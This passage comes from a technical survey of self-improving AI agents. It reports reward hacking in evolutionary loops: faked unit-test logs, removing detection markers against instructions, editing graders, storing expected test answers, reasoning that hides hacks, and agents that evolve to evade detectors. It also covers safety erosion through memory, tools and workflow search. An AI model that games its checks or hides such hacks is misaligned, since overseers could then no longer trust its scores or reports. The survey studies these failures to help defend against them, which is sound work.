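A wrong retirement is hard to notice because the agent stops using the skill and so produces no more evidence about it. Suppose the coding agent has a tool that repairs corrupted repositories. Only one task in 200 needs it, but the agent always fails that task without the tool and always succeeds with it. The tool therefore raises the overall success rate by half a percentage point. A test of 60 tasks has a 74% chance of including no corrupted repository, so a knock-out test would usually show no benefit from the tool. If going without the tool leads to lost data, half a point also greatly understates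 its value.

The systems above differ in how they treat such a tool. It would take about 20,000 tasks to reach Ratchet's minimum of 100 trials, though Ratchet's limit of 50 skills could force it out sooner. SELM leaves the utility of an unused skill unchanged, but the editing model can still vote the skill down or delete it. TrackRL protects the tool until it has ten comparisons, but it also protects every useless skill that the agent rarely retrieves.

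Deleting a tool by mistake does more harm if the model could not write it again. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills that a model had rewritten 30 times without feedback. Content outside what the model already knew disappeared 49.5 percentage points more often than other content. The gap was between 40.7 and 52.5 points with other judges or when the judging was repeated. The experiment concerns rewriting, but content the model did not already know would also be the hardest to recover after a deletion, for example an undocumented command option that the agent once found by accident.

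Deletion is rarely necessary, because the problems come from retrieving skills and not from storing them. Ratchet marks a retired skill as inactive and keeps its text and trial records, so the skill can return later. Wang and colleagues also recommend making retirement reversible, and deciding it separately for each model. For the repair tool, the operator could also save the corrupted repository that first led the agent to write it, and test the tool on that repository before deciding whether to retire it.

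## Finding versions that game the score

A system that uses a test to decide which tools to keep will also keep tools that only help the agent pass the test. The same is true of whole versions of the agent. An agent that games the score on a single job gives the user one bad result, but in a loop that selects on the score, the trick also affects what the system builds next.

### How a trick takes over an archive

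Suppose an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's holds eleven agents that each solve 40% of the tasks and have no children, but one uses a trick that raises its measured score to 90%. The machine's formula for choosing parents gives that agent a weight of 0.982 and each of the others 0.269. The agent with the trick then has a 27% chance of becoming the next parent, compared with 9% if its score were accurate. Its children start as copies of its code, so they inherit the trick. Once it has two children that also score 90%, the three together have a 46% chance of supplying the next parent.

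An agent that games the score does more damage than one that gets lucky, because its children inherit the trick and score high too. A lucky agent's children are measured afresh and usually score lower. Running every task four times reduces the effect of luck but doesn't expose a trick that works on every run. Clade scores increase the damage because every descendant with the trick adds to the ancestor's credit. A loop with a single incumbent gets stuck, because it will keep an incumbent that scores 90% by a trick and reject a rewrite that solves 50% of the tasks without one.

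Inflated scores can be enormous. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a system that evolves programs much as AlphaEvolve does. Its task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best valid total was about 2.636, but with GPT-5.2-Codex and no check for hacks, Vesper's top recorded score was over ten billion.

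### Fitting the search set

When Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on secure coding, they repeatedly found children whose code was tailored to the specific bugs in the search tasks. One child treated every bug as the same kind of out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory, and repaired them all the same way. Another worked through a fixed list of fixes for out-of-bounds writes. These fixes worked often enough on the 30 search tasks for the children to score well.

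Yu and colleagues say this is why the evolved agent's security gain vanished on held-out tasks with unfamiliar kinds of crash, but it may be only part of the reason. Another 30 held-out tasks had crashes from the same families as the search set, so the hardcoded assumptions should have helped. Yet the evolved agent scored 66.7% on security there, the same as the unevolved harness. It seems to have adapted to the particular tasks in the search set as well as to their kinds of bug.

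Harmony Harness has an editing step that looks for this kind of code, such as fixed file paths, task names and over-tuned thresholds. It either rewrites the code so that the agent looks up the information while running, or moves it to a folder that loads only for that benchmark. Yu and colleagues saw no hardcoded crash types in their own runs and credit this step. Their direct test of the step is weak evidence, since it used only six tasks and the agent solved just one more with the step in each of two comparisons.

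Yu and colleagues also report a perfect security score for an agent that wrote insecure code. In this variant of Harmony Harness, the model that edits the agent could read the grader's raw error output, and the system accepted any child whose functional pass rate did not fall. The search reported 100% for function, security and both together, compared with 46.7% for both together from the unevolved harness on the same 30 tasks. Yu and colleagues discovered that the code was not secure when they read the winning agent's records.

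The Harmony Harness paper attributes the gaming to the variant's acceptance rule, which used scores from the same tasks the editing model was trying to improve on. That explanation is incomplete. Harmony Harness's normal rule also accepts children on their search scores, and the variant changed both the rule and what the editing model could read. The variant's rule ignored security, so its perfect security score may owe more to the editing model's access to raw grader output.

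### Faking evidence

Sakana AI describes a Darwin Gödel Machine agent that should have run unit tests on its changes. It ran no tests, but wrote a log that looked like the output of a successful run. The log then became part of the text the agent was working from, and in later steps the agent treated its changes as tested.

Sakana AI counts this as reward hacking, though the label is debatable because the benchmark's own tests decided the score, and a fake log could not make those pass. The log did mislead the agent, and would mislead anyone who used it as evidence. The risk is greater in a system like SelfSearch, where each generation's records guide the next generation's edits.

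An agent's explanations can be equally misleading. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SELM, trained four small open models on coding tasks with a test program that submissions could manipulate. All four learned to manipulate it. For two of the models, nearly all the reasoning that accompanied hacked submissions hid the hack or presented it as legitimate, compared with about 30% for the other two.

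### Changing the scorer or the detector

Sakana AI next asked the machine to fix its habit of making up tool output. The researchers added special markers to tool use and wrote a scoring function that relied on them to detect made-up output. Many of the resulting versions addressed the problem. Some instead removed the markers, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The function could then no longer detect made-up output, and it gave one of these versions a perfect score.

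Yu and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can edit the grader. They ran their system without its isolated container and without restoring the scoring files. The agent immediately targeted the evaluation file, and its reported scores were 100% on every measure.

An agent can game a scorer without write access to it. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, but that function still has to handle whatever a program returns. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician described a program that created its own type of list and changed what the list's length meant. Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in these experiments but give no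 rate.

Before each experiment, a critique agent checked the set-up for known loopholes. It caught common ones, but new hacks still appeared during the search. The mathematicians typically started with short runs, checked the results, tightened the evaluation and started again.

An agent can also edit the scoring to repair it. The evolved AIDE² agent includes a patch to a broken scoring script, which may well have made scores more accurate. But an agent still changed part of an evaluation, and a loop that permits helpful patches cannot easily block harmful ones. The private grade that Srikanth and colleagues use for selection offers some protection, provided the patched script has no part in it. It is safer for the agent to report the fault and a person to fix it. The operator should then rescore the stored versions, because scores from before and after the repair are not comparable.

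### Whether a longer search helps

Hacks might be a symptom of unfinished work that disappears as the search goes on. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested this on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Held-out tests combine the same features. The measure of reward hacking is

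gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

For example, one database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join tables, group rows and filter groups, but failed when a query needed all three.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search with all three search methods, and the gap at the 90th percentile also persisted and often grew in later steps. The worst gap increased with program size, from 21 points for programs of under 10,000 lines to 100 points for those over 25,000 lines.

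In one search, an agent building a compiler produced a working version that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another version stored the expected answers to the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Because the search ranked versions by their scores on the visible tests, it selected the version with stored answers and discarded the working one.

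Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. A program can fail on combined features because they are hard to build, and they found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare. When they added combined-feature tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. SpecBench is good evidence that more search does not make a visible score trustworthy, but weaker evidence of how often agents cheat. It also covers searches for programs, in which the agents themselves did not evolve.

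### Whether hacks spread between agents

Tricks may also spread between lineages in systems like AlphaEvolve and the Mendel Gödel Machine, where the model can see work from other lineages. Hu and colleagues tested whether hacks can spread through examples by giving coding agents 3, 5 or 10 solutions that one of their trained hackers had written for other tasks. They counted a new solution as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed test program and failed a stricter one. The table gives the percentage of solutions that were hacks.

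| Model that saw the examples | 3 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The trick in these examples looked like ordinary test configuration. A second hacker's trick, which had no obvious place in a solution, spread much less. Claude Opus 4.7 copied it 18.6% of the time after ten examples. Most of the open models rarely copied either trick, perhaps because they could not work out how to use them.

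Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent's passing solutions became the next agent's examples. Across all tasks, honest solutions tended to dilute the hacks, but on hard tasks, hacks survived in several chains after the agent that introduced them had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one trick became more common with each step, and the agents justified it in their code more often and more persuasively.

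A short calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose each agent sees k examples. Let θ be the chance that it hacks when exactly one example is a hack, and u the chance that it solves the task honestly when none is. While hacks are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing solutions by about

k × θ / u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.05, the factor is 0.42 if agents solve 60% of tasks honestly, so the hack dies out. If they solve only 20%, the factor is 1.25 and the hack spreads.

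The original hackers in this study came from training, not from an evolving archive, so the rates may differ in such an archive. The chains did include a crude form of selection, because only passing solutions moved on. An archive that also favours high scores would probably help a hack spread further.

### Protecting the scorer and the records

Harmony Harness saves the evaluator, task definitions and tests before every edit and restores them afterwards. Each evaluation runs in a container that has no network access and never contains the held-out tasks. The agent can still edit its self-tests, and the easiest way to get past a failing one is to delete it. Yu and colleagues therefore reject any child version that lacks one of its parent's named test assertions. This check catches deletions but can miss a test that keeps its assertions and becomes easier to pass.

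These measures stop an agent from rewriting the grader, but the meaningless perfect score arose with all the protections for the scoring files in place. They also would not stop a program that exploits the scorer through its output. Hu and colleagues' stricter test program blocks some of these tricks by running the solution in a separate process and comparing its output as plain text. It blocked all three tricks they studied, but it still passed solutions that had answers to the test cases written into them.

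Records also need protection. Zhang and colleagues explain that agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the code that maintains the archive and chooses parents. Sakana AI found the missing markers by tracing changes through the lineage. This requires someone to inspect the changes, which is feasible for 80 agents but not for an AlphaEvolve run with tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly checked images and the mathematical objects that the programs produced. Test logs should come from the software that runs the tests, because an agent that can write its own log can fake it.

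### What held-out tasks miss

Held-out tasks exposed both the hardcoded crash types and the compiler that looked up its answers. They work less well against a trick that exploits a flaw in the scorer. For example, a program that redefines length will score just as well on new tasks if the same scorer grades them. A held-out set therefore needs a separately written scorer as well as separate tasks.

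Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small gap still doesn't prove a program is correct, because the held-out tests are also finite. They cite the EvilGenie benchmark, where language models judging the code detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

### A second agent that inspects candidates

Vesper uses a judge of this kind. After a program is scored, a separate inspector agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Flagged programs cannot become parents. The table shows results for a budget of 40 million tokens, with two runs per row. Program counts and flagged shares are averages, and the last column gives the better of the two runs. For runs without the inspector, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3, which are impossible, before reporting the best.

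| Model | Inspector | Programs | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 452 | n/a | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 110 | n/a | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the inspector improved results with the stronger model, but the best valid scores are the same with and without it. The runs with the inspector also produced a quarter fewer programs from the same budget. On this problem, discarding impossible scores at the end was enough. That works only for blatant hacks, and only when the operator knows which scores are impossible.

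They also conclude that more capable models hack more. The inspector was GPT-5.1-Codex-mini in every run, so it may have missed hacks by that same model. But the smaller model recorded no impossible scores even without an inspector, which supports their conclusion for blatant hacks. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results are compatible, because a weak model can leave a large gap without exploiting anything if it fails to build what the specification requires.

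When the agents using GPT-5.2-Codex could also search a database of earlier attempts, the flagged share rose to 16.6%. They may have learned tricks from the earlier attempts, but two runs are too few to tell.

Ishibashi and colleagues publish no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the inspector. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark called TRACE, on which GPT-5.2 detected 63% of reward hacks. If 28 of 350 candidates were hacks, an inspector with that detection rate would flag about 18 and miss about 10, any of which could become a parent. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the 322 legitimate candidates, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would add about 16 false alarms, and nearly half of the programs it barred would be legitimate. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of hacks that got through, but that separate reviewers could also reject genuine solutions.

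### A judge tested on planted cases

Harmony Harness has another judge, which checks for edits that fit only the search tasks. It receives the difference between the parent's code and the child's, and the stated reason for the edit, and returns a risk between 0 and 1. The system rejects the child if the risk is above a threshold. Yu and colleagues do not show the judge the logs of failed tasks, because almost any edit seems reasonable next to the failure it addresses.

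They calibrated the judge on a test with known answers. They made copies of five real children and planted one fault in each copy, using 11 kinds of fault in all. Some were obvious, such as code that names a particular task. Others were harder to spot, such as a constant tuned to the search set, or advice that sounds general but holds only for that set's mix of crashes. Four further edits served as controls that look suspicious but should work anywhere, such as a general tool named after the benchmark. The judge rated every copy three times without knowing which copies had faults, and the majority verdict counted.

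For the subtlest faults and the controls, Yu and colleagues check the label by running the agents and calculating

(gain on the search tasks) − (gain on the held-out tasks)

If a planted fault raises the search score from 50% to 60% and lowers the held-out score from 45% to 43%, the difference between the two changes is 10 − (−2) = 12 points, and the label does not change. With 30 search tasks, a 10-point gain is only three tasks, so chance could produce a wrong label.

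Yu and colleagues describe this procedure in detail but publish no detection or false-alarm rates for it. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because the five unmodified children and 20 controls provide only 25 chances for a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of sound edits would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of them, if its errors are independent. Yu and colleagues also point out that the test covers only the faults its designers thought of, so they use the judge as a first screen that takes little compute, before the held-out tasks.

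### Selecting with a detector or only observing

An operator can use any of these detectors to bar candidates, or can record the results without acting on them during the search. Barring stops known hacks from being passed on to new candidates, but it favours hacks that the detector misses. Suppose 100 candidates contain hacks and the detector recognises 63 of them. The remaining 37 will pass on kinds of hack that it does not recognise. The detector then flags fewer candidates, even if hacks are just as common.

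The marker removal in the Darwin Gödel Machine is an extreme case because the detector's output was the score. Hu and colleagues cite related evidence from model training. Baker and colleagues (2025) and Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that penalising models for revealing hacks can teach them to hide the hacks.

Joel Lehman and colleagues describe an older example from Avida in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Charles Ofria wanted to study mutations in a population whose members did not get faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system ran it in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they seemed dead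 in the test but copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. These programs were far too simple to understand that anyone was testing them. Deleting those that used their faster methods during the test was enough to produce this behaviour.

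Using a detector only to observe avoids this pressure and gives a more reliable estimate of how common hacks are, but it lets them multiply. A reasonable compromise is to reject candidates with one detector and observe with a second, built differently, whose results are hidden from both the editing model and the acceptance rule. If the second finds more hacks while the first finds fewer, the hacks are probably evolving to evade the first. The operator can then stop the run, close the loophole and restart from a version that predates the hack. Restarting also selects against the hacks the second detector finds, but much more weakly, because a run has few restarts and hundreds of candidates.

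Ofria eventually solved the problem by dropping the separate test, so the organisms had no test to recognise. Instead, he tracked copying rates in the main population and removed any organism that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

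## Checking for unsafe traits that selection carried along

An agent can earn its score without cheating and still become more dangerous. The coding agent may fix more bugs than its ancestors and also write malware they would have refused to write. If no test in the loop contains a harmful request, the operator won't see the change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this misevolution, meaning self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

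### How an unmeasured trait changes

When a loop scores whole agents, an unsafe trait can persist, just as a useless tool can, because the rest of the agent scores well. Biologists call this hitchhiking. How safety changes over many rounds depends on how it relates to the score.

If half the versions in an archive refuse 90% of harmful requests and the other half refuse 50%, the average refusal rate is 70%. If caution doesn't affect how many bugs a version fixes, both kinds have the same number of children on average, and the average refusal rate changes only by chance. But cautious versions might also hesitate to run unfamiliar commands and so fix fewer bugs. If the less cautious versions have 1.5 times as many children, and children inherit their parent's refusal rate, the average falls to 66% after one generation and to about 55% after five.

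Safety can also decline without selection. An agent that refuses 99% of harmful requests has almost no room to improve on that measure, so random changes to its behaviour will mostly lower it. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training may be shallow and easy to erode, which would make such declines common.

An operator needs to know which process is at work. If the score favours unsafe versions, adding safety to the score should help. If the agent becomes less safe only because it accumulates text and tools, the operator has to check what it stores.

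### A search that favoured fuller answers

Shao and colleagues tested several kinds of self-improvement, using models from 2024 and 2025. Their clearest case of selection is a search over workflows, the sequences of model calls that produce an answer. They used a published method, AFlow, to improve a workflow that began as a single call to Qwen2.5-72B. Over 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

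The researchers then gave the first workflow and the best one 160 requests for malicious code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The winning workflow looks harmless. It generates three answers and has the model choose one. In one case, one answer contained working code for communicating with an attacker's server, while another only printed messages imitating this communication. The model chose the working code because it was more detailed.

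A preference for fuller answers could explain most of the fall. If each of the three answers had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always chose a non-refusal when there was one, the workflow would refuse only when all three were refusals, which would happen 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time. This is close to the measured 5.6%. But the three answers are probably not independent, because the model ran at a setting with little randomness, so other parts of the workflow may also have contributed.

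The result also doesn't prove that selection on accuracy favoured unsafe workflows. The rejected workflows might have been just as unsafe, and finding out would require testing them too.

### Habits learned from memory

No versions competed in the memory experiments. SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. On a sample of 50 tasks, its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. With the strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate on the malicious-code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

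A second experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This is a weak form of selection among behaviours, because ratings influence which past actions the agent imitates. The ten-query tests could show an abrupt collapse but were too small to estimate how often one happens.

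For a larger comparison, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new query. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the history. With it, the automatic judge found unsafe behaviour in 14 of the 40 cases for GPT-5 and 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in one run. In a medical case where past users had given low ratings to advice to go to hospital, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Claude 4 Sonnet disregarded the ratings in such a case and told the user to call the emergency services. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the rates measure how easily a misleading history influences a model, not how often real histories mislead.

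An agent can become less safe even when its experience contains nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored experience only from harmless tasks. In a simulated household, attacks on them soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. Safety declined further in longer runs of more than 800 steps.

### Tools that are safe only in their first setting

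To study tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive file. In the second, the same operation could be dangerous, for example because the archive contained a file path that led out of the chosen folder and into the system's password file.

Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, failing in 14 of 25 cases (56%), and GPT-4o did worst, failing in 19 (76%). With so few cases, the ranking is not very informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, though its verdicts on two other models agreed fairly well with those of human judges.

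The failures had two causes. In 34.5% of all cases, the tool itself had a flaw. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. An auditor who inspects a tool when it enters the library can catch only the first kind, about half of the failures. In one example outside the 25 pairs, an agent wrote a tool to find names, phone numbers and similar details in customer data. It later used the tool on medical records and left in the ages and postal codes, which can also identify a patient.

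This experiment involved no selection among tools. The agent stored what it wrote and used it again.

The test with outside code is narrower still: it measures how well a model inspects code, since each refusal is a single decision about one project. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, which gave 371 samples, and checked whether agents would turn them into tools. The best of six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 27 samples (7.28%), and GPT-4o refused one. The result matters for self-improving agents because they keep using the tools they accept.

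Retraining a model's weights can also make it less safe. Like selection, retraining optimizes for a score, but it adjusts weights rather than choosing among stored versions. Shao and colleagues found that safety fell after self-training in every model they tested, including models that practised only on coding problems the models had set themselves. The researchers checked one model's training data and found nothing harmful in it. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the rate at which SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, completed unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

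### What warnings in the prompt achieved

The simplest remedy Shao and colleagues tried was a warning in the prompt. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as a reference and decide independently. For outside code, they told it to assess the project and refuse if it was unsafe. For the workflow, they gave the final step an instruction to avoid harmful answers.

| Experiment | Measure | Before self-improvement | After | After, with warning |
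|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow search | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of strategies | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory with ratings | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Outside code (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | n/a | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The warning about outside code helped most, but about 115 of the 371 malicious samples were still accepted. In the other three experiments, most of the damage remained. The warning about memory modestly improved safety, apparently without hurting the coding agent's performance, as its success rate on the 50 SWE-bench tasks stayed at 60%. After self-training, an additional round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

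Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for flaws and having a model judge the tool again when the agent uses it in a new context. They did not test this proposal, but the second check addresses the half of the failures that the first would miss.

### Newer models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the Mendel Gödel Machine) repeated the memory and tool tests with 11 newer models. Some of them also worked on Shao's study, so this is not an independent replication. Unsafe reuse of tools averaged 43%, compared with 65.5% in the older study, and ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. But agents adopted between 82% and 95% of the malicious projects, so newer models were hardly better at spotting bad code without a warning.

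The report gives a rate of zero before self-improvement for both tool tests. For tool reuse, the rate is zero by definition, because the measure counts only failures with a stored tool and an agent without a library has no stored tools. A better baseline would be an agent that writes a new tool for the second task.

In the customer-service cases, 10 of the 11 models behaved unsafely 90 to 100% of the time with the misleading history, compared with 0 to 10% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not behave unsafely in any of the four fields. The sales cases are less informative because the other 10 models already failed 40 to 80% of them without a history.

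Warnings worked very well for some models but barely helped others. With a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 3% of the malicious projects instead of 86%, but Kimi K2 still adopted 87%. In the memory test, a warning reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to 0% but left them at 100% in customer service. Liu and colleagues also call it alarming that warnings made two models worse in sales, but each field had ten cases, and the rise from eight unsafe responses to ten could be chance.

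In one of their experiments, however, safety improved. They let agents read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours and rewrite their own standing instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid commands in web pages. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the weakest model and from one to zero for the strongest. Of the 100 most popular posts on the site, 34 discussed safety, so the agents had probably learned caution from their reading. All four results depend on a single set of instructions, but they suggest that safety traits can also improve without being selected for. Similarly, reward hacking fell in AIDE², although the system's grade did not measure it.

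### Comparing an evolved agent with its twin

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so comparing an agent before and after self-improvement leaves some doubt about what caused any change. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each evolving agent with a twin that does not evolve. Its 48 task sequences are for a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In the first half of a sequence, the evolving agent may change its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch off further changes and run safety tests on both agents. A failure counts only if the twin stays safe and a judge traces the failure to an earlier change.

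Evolved agents completed more of the safety-test tasks than their twins in all but one comparison, and every combination of model and editable part produced safety failures. The researchers searched for tasks that the twin would complete safely and the evolved agent would not, rewriting each task up to five times, so these rates don't measure how often an operator should expect failures. SEABench does show that such failures can occur without an attacker, and with models as recent as GPT-5.6 Luna.

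In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace single skills in a similar way. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends the files out again.

Each of the 25 test episodes has 21 tasks. Blocks of harmful tasks alternate with blocks of related harmless ones, and the last three tasks are harmless. The system deletes everything except the skill library between tasks, so any harm that carries over must come from a skill. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final tasks. An attacker wrote nine of the 21 tasks in each episode, so these results apply to agents that receive malicious requests. Learning improved performance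 on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17, so comparing only performance on harmless tasks would have missed the danger.

Mao and colleagues also test a remedy called SafeEvolve, which checks skills both when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them. A model reads each new skill and marks any unsafe passages, and a second step may delete or narrow them but never add text. When the agent looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk, and it retires skills that repeatedly lead to harm. In the final tasks, harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Performance on harmless tasks during learning stayed within 0.4 points, but the repairs sometimes removed steps that later tasks needed. A second variant first tries each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks. It cut harm by nearly as much, 16.0 points, and kept performance in the final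 tasks within 1.3 points.

### When the tools are safety checks

An agent can also write its own safety checks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, present a system for this called EVOLVE. (They are a different group from the one behind SelfSearch.) Each guardrail tool is a short program that reads the user's request and the agent's planned action, and reports whether it has found a risk. The system works as follows:

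1. A model analyses the request and the planned action, names the risk, and decides whether a tool is needed. If so, it writes one.
2. A second model looks for a similar tool for the same risk in the library. If it finds one, it merges the two.
3. The system runs the tool in an isolated environment.
4. An auditor model checks the tool's code for ten known kinds of security weakness.
5. If the tool fails, the auditor repairs and rechecks it, for up to three rounds. The system discards tools that still fail and adds the others to the library.

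The prompts list the ten weaknesses and tell the model to avoid them. With DeepSeek or GPT-4o as the model, an average of more than 20% of the new tools still had at least one weakness. One tool, meant to protect a request to share genetic data, wrote sensitive information to a log file.

Four security researchers checked samples of the tools without seeing the auditor's verdicts. They found weaknesses in 86 of 360 tools before repair and in 26 of 360 after it. The auditor had missed six of those 26, which could therefore have entered the library.

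The audit checks whether a guardrail is secure, not whether it detects danger. One published privacy tool looks for phrases such as "bypass security" in an action's text and for transfers to places such as public folders. An agent could leak data without matching any of these patterns.

With the finished tool library, GPT-4o's accuracy at telling safe actions from unsafe ones rose from 62.7% to 78.2% on 252 cases. GPT-4o already caught 98% of the unsafe actions without the tools, so the gain came mainly from fewer false alarms. The system had built the library from the same 252 cases, so Yang and colleagues would need new ones to show how well it generalises.

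Guardrails that change along with the agent also can't be the standard for measuring its safety. If both become more permissive, the agent will appear as safe as before.

### A regression routine for safety

Software engineers run regression tests after each change to make sure that old functions still work. An operator of a self-improving agent can do the same for safety. The checklist by Shao and colleagues includes a safety test before any change goes live, a log that the agent cannot alter, and a tested way of returning to an earlier version. A workable routine has these steps:

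1. Before the run, write a fixed set of safety tasks and keep a frozen copy of the original agent. Include harmful requests, tasks with both a safe and an unsafe solution, and harmless requests that look suspicious. Without the last kind, an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect result.
2. Run each accepted version on the whole set, and compare it with both its parent and the original agent.
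3. If safety has fallen, return to the last version that passed, and find the responsible change.
4. With every tool, store the conditions under which it passed, such as the type of data and who may see the output. Test the tool again when the agent uses it under other conditions.
5. Keep a second set of safety tasks whose results never influence selection.

The comparison with the original agent catches slow declines. An operator might accept any version whose refusal rate is at most five points below its parent's. Forty changes that each lower the rate by one point would then all pass, and the rate would fall by 40 points in total. Nobody would notice the one-point drops, because a refusal rate of about 90% measured on 160 requests has a standard error of 2.4 points.

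Pairing the results by task makes the comparison more sensitive. If the new version fails 12 tasks that the original passed, and passes 2 that the original failed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

The fourth step deals with tools like the one for customer data. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that a system may keep a successful strategy but omit the conditions that made it appropriate. For example, the text-search tool from the first example is harmless while the agent works on public code, but in a company's private settings folder it could copy passwords into the agent's log.

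The second set is a held-out check, because versions may come to behave differently on the first set than they do elsewhere, as the Avida organisms did in their test.

The routine also needs a clear definition of a version. Liu and colleagues found that agents in OpenClaw, the software used in the Moltbook experiment, stored what they learned in six places, including notes, logs, program code and standing instructions. Restoring only the code would leave the rest in place. An agent with a growing memory can also change without a new version, as when the refund habit appeared within ten rounds, so the operator should test it at regular intervals.

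The cost of safety testing depends on how many versions the loop keeps. Running 160 safety tasks on each version would have taken 1,120 test runs for the seven accepted rewrites in AIDE²'s main run, and 6,560 for the 41 children in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. A loop with a large archive could save money by testing only versions that are about to become parents or go into use.

A stronger measure is to include safety in the score, as Harmony Harness does with security. The loop then searches for safer versions instead of only rejecting less safe ones, but it also rewards versions that game the safety test.

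### Whether selection favours selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks makes a much broader claim about selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, even if nobody wants them to. The argument has four main premises:

1. Natural selection does not require biology. It occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how well they spread.
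2. AI systems will meet these conditions. Developers will make many variants, copy the ones that do well, and drop the others.
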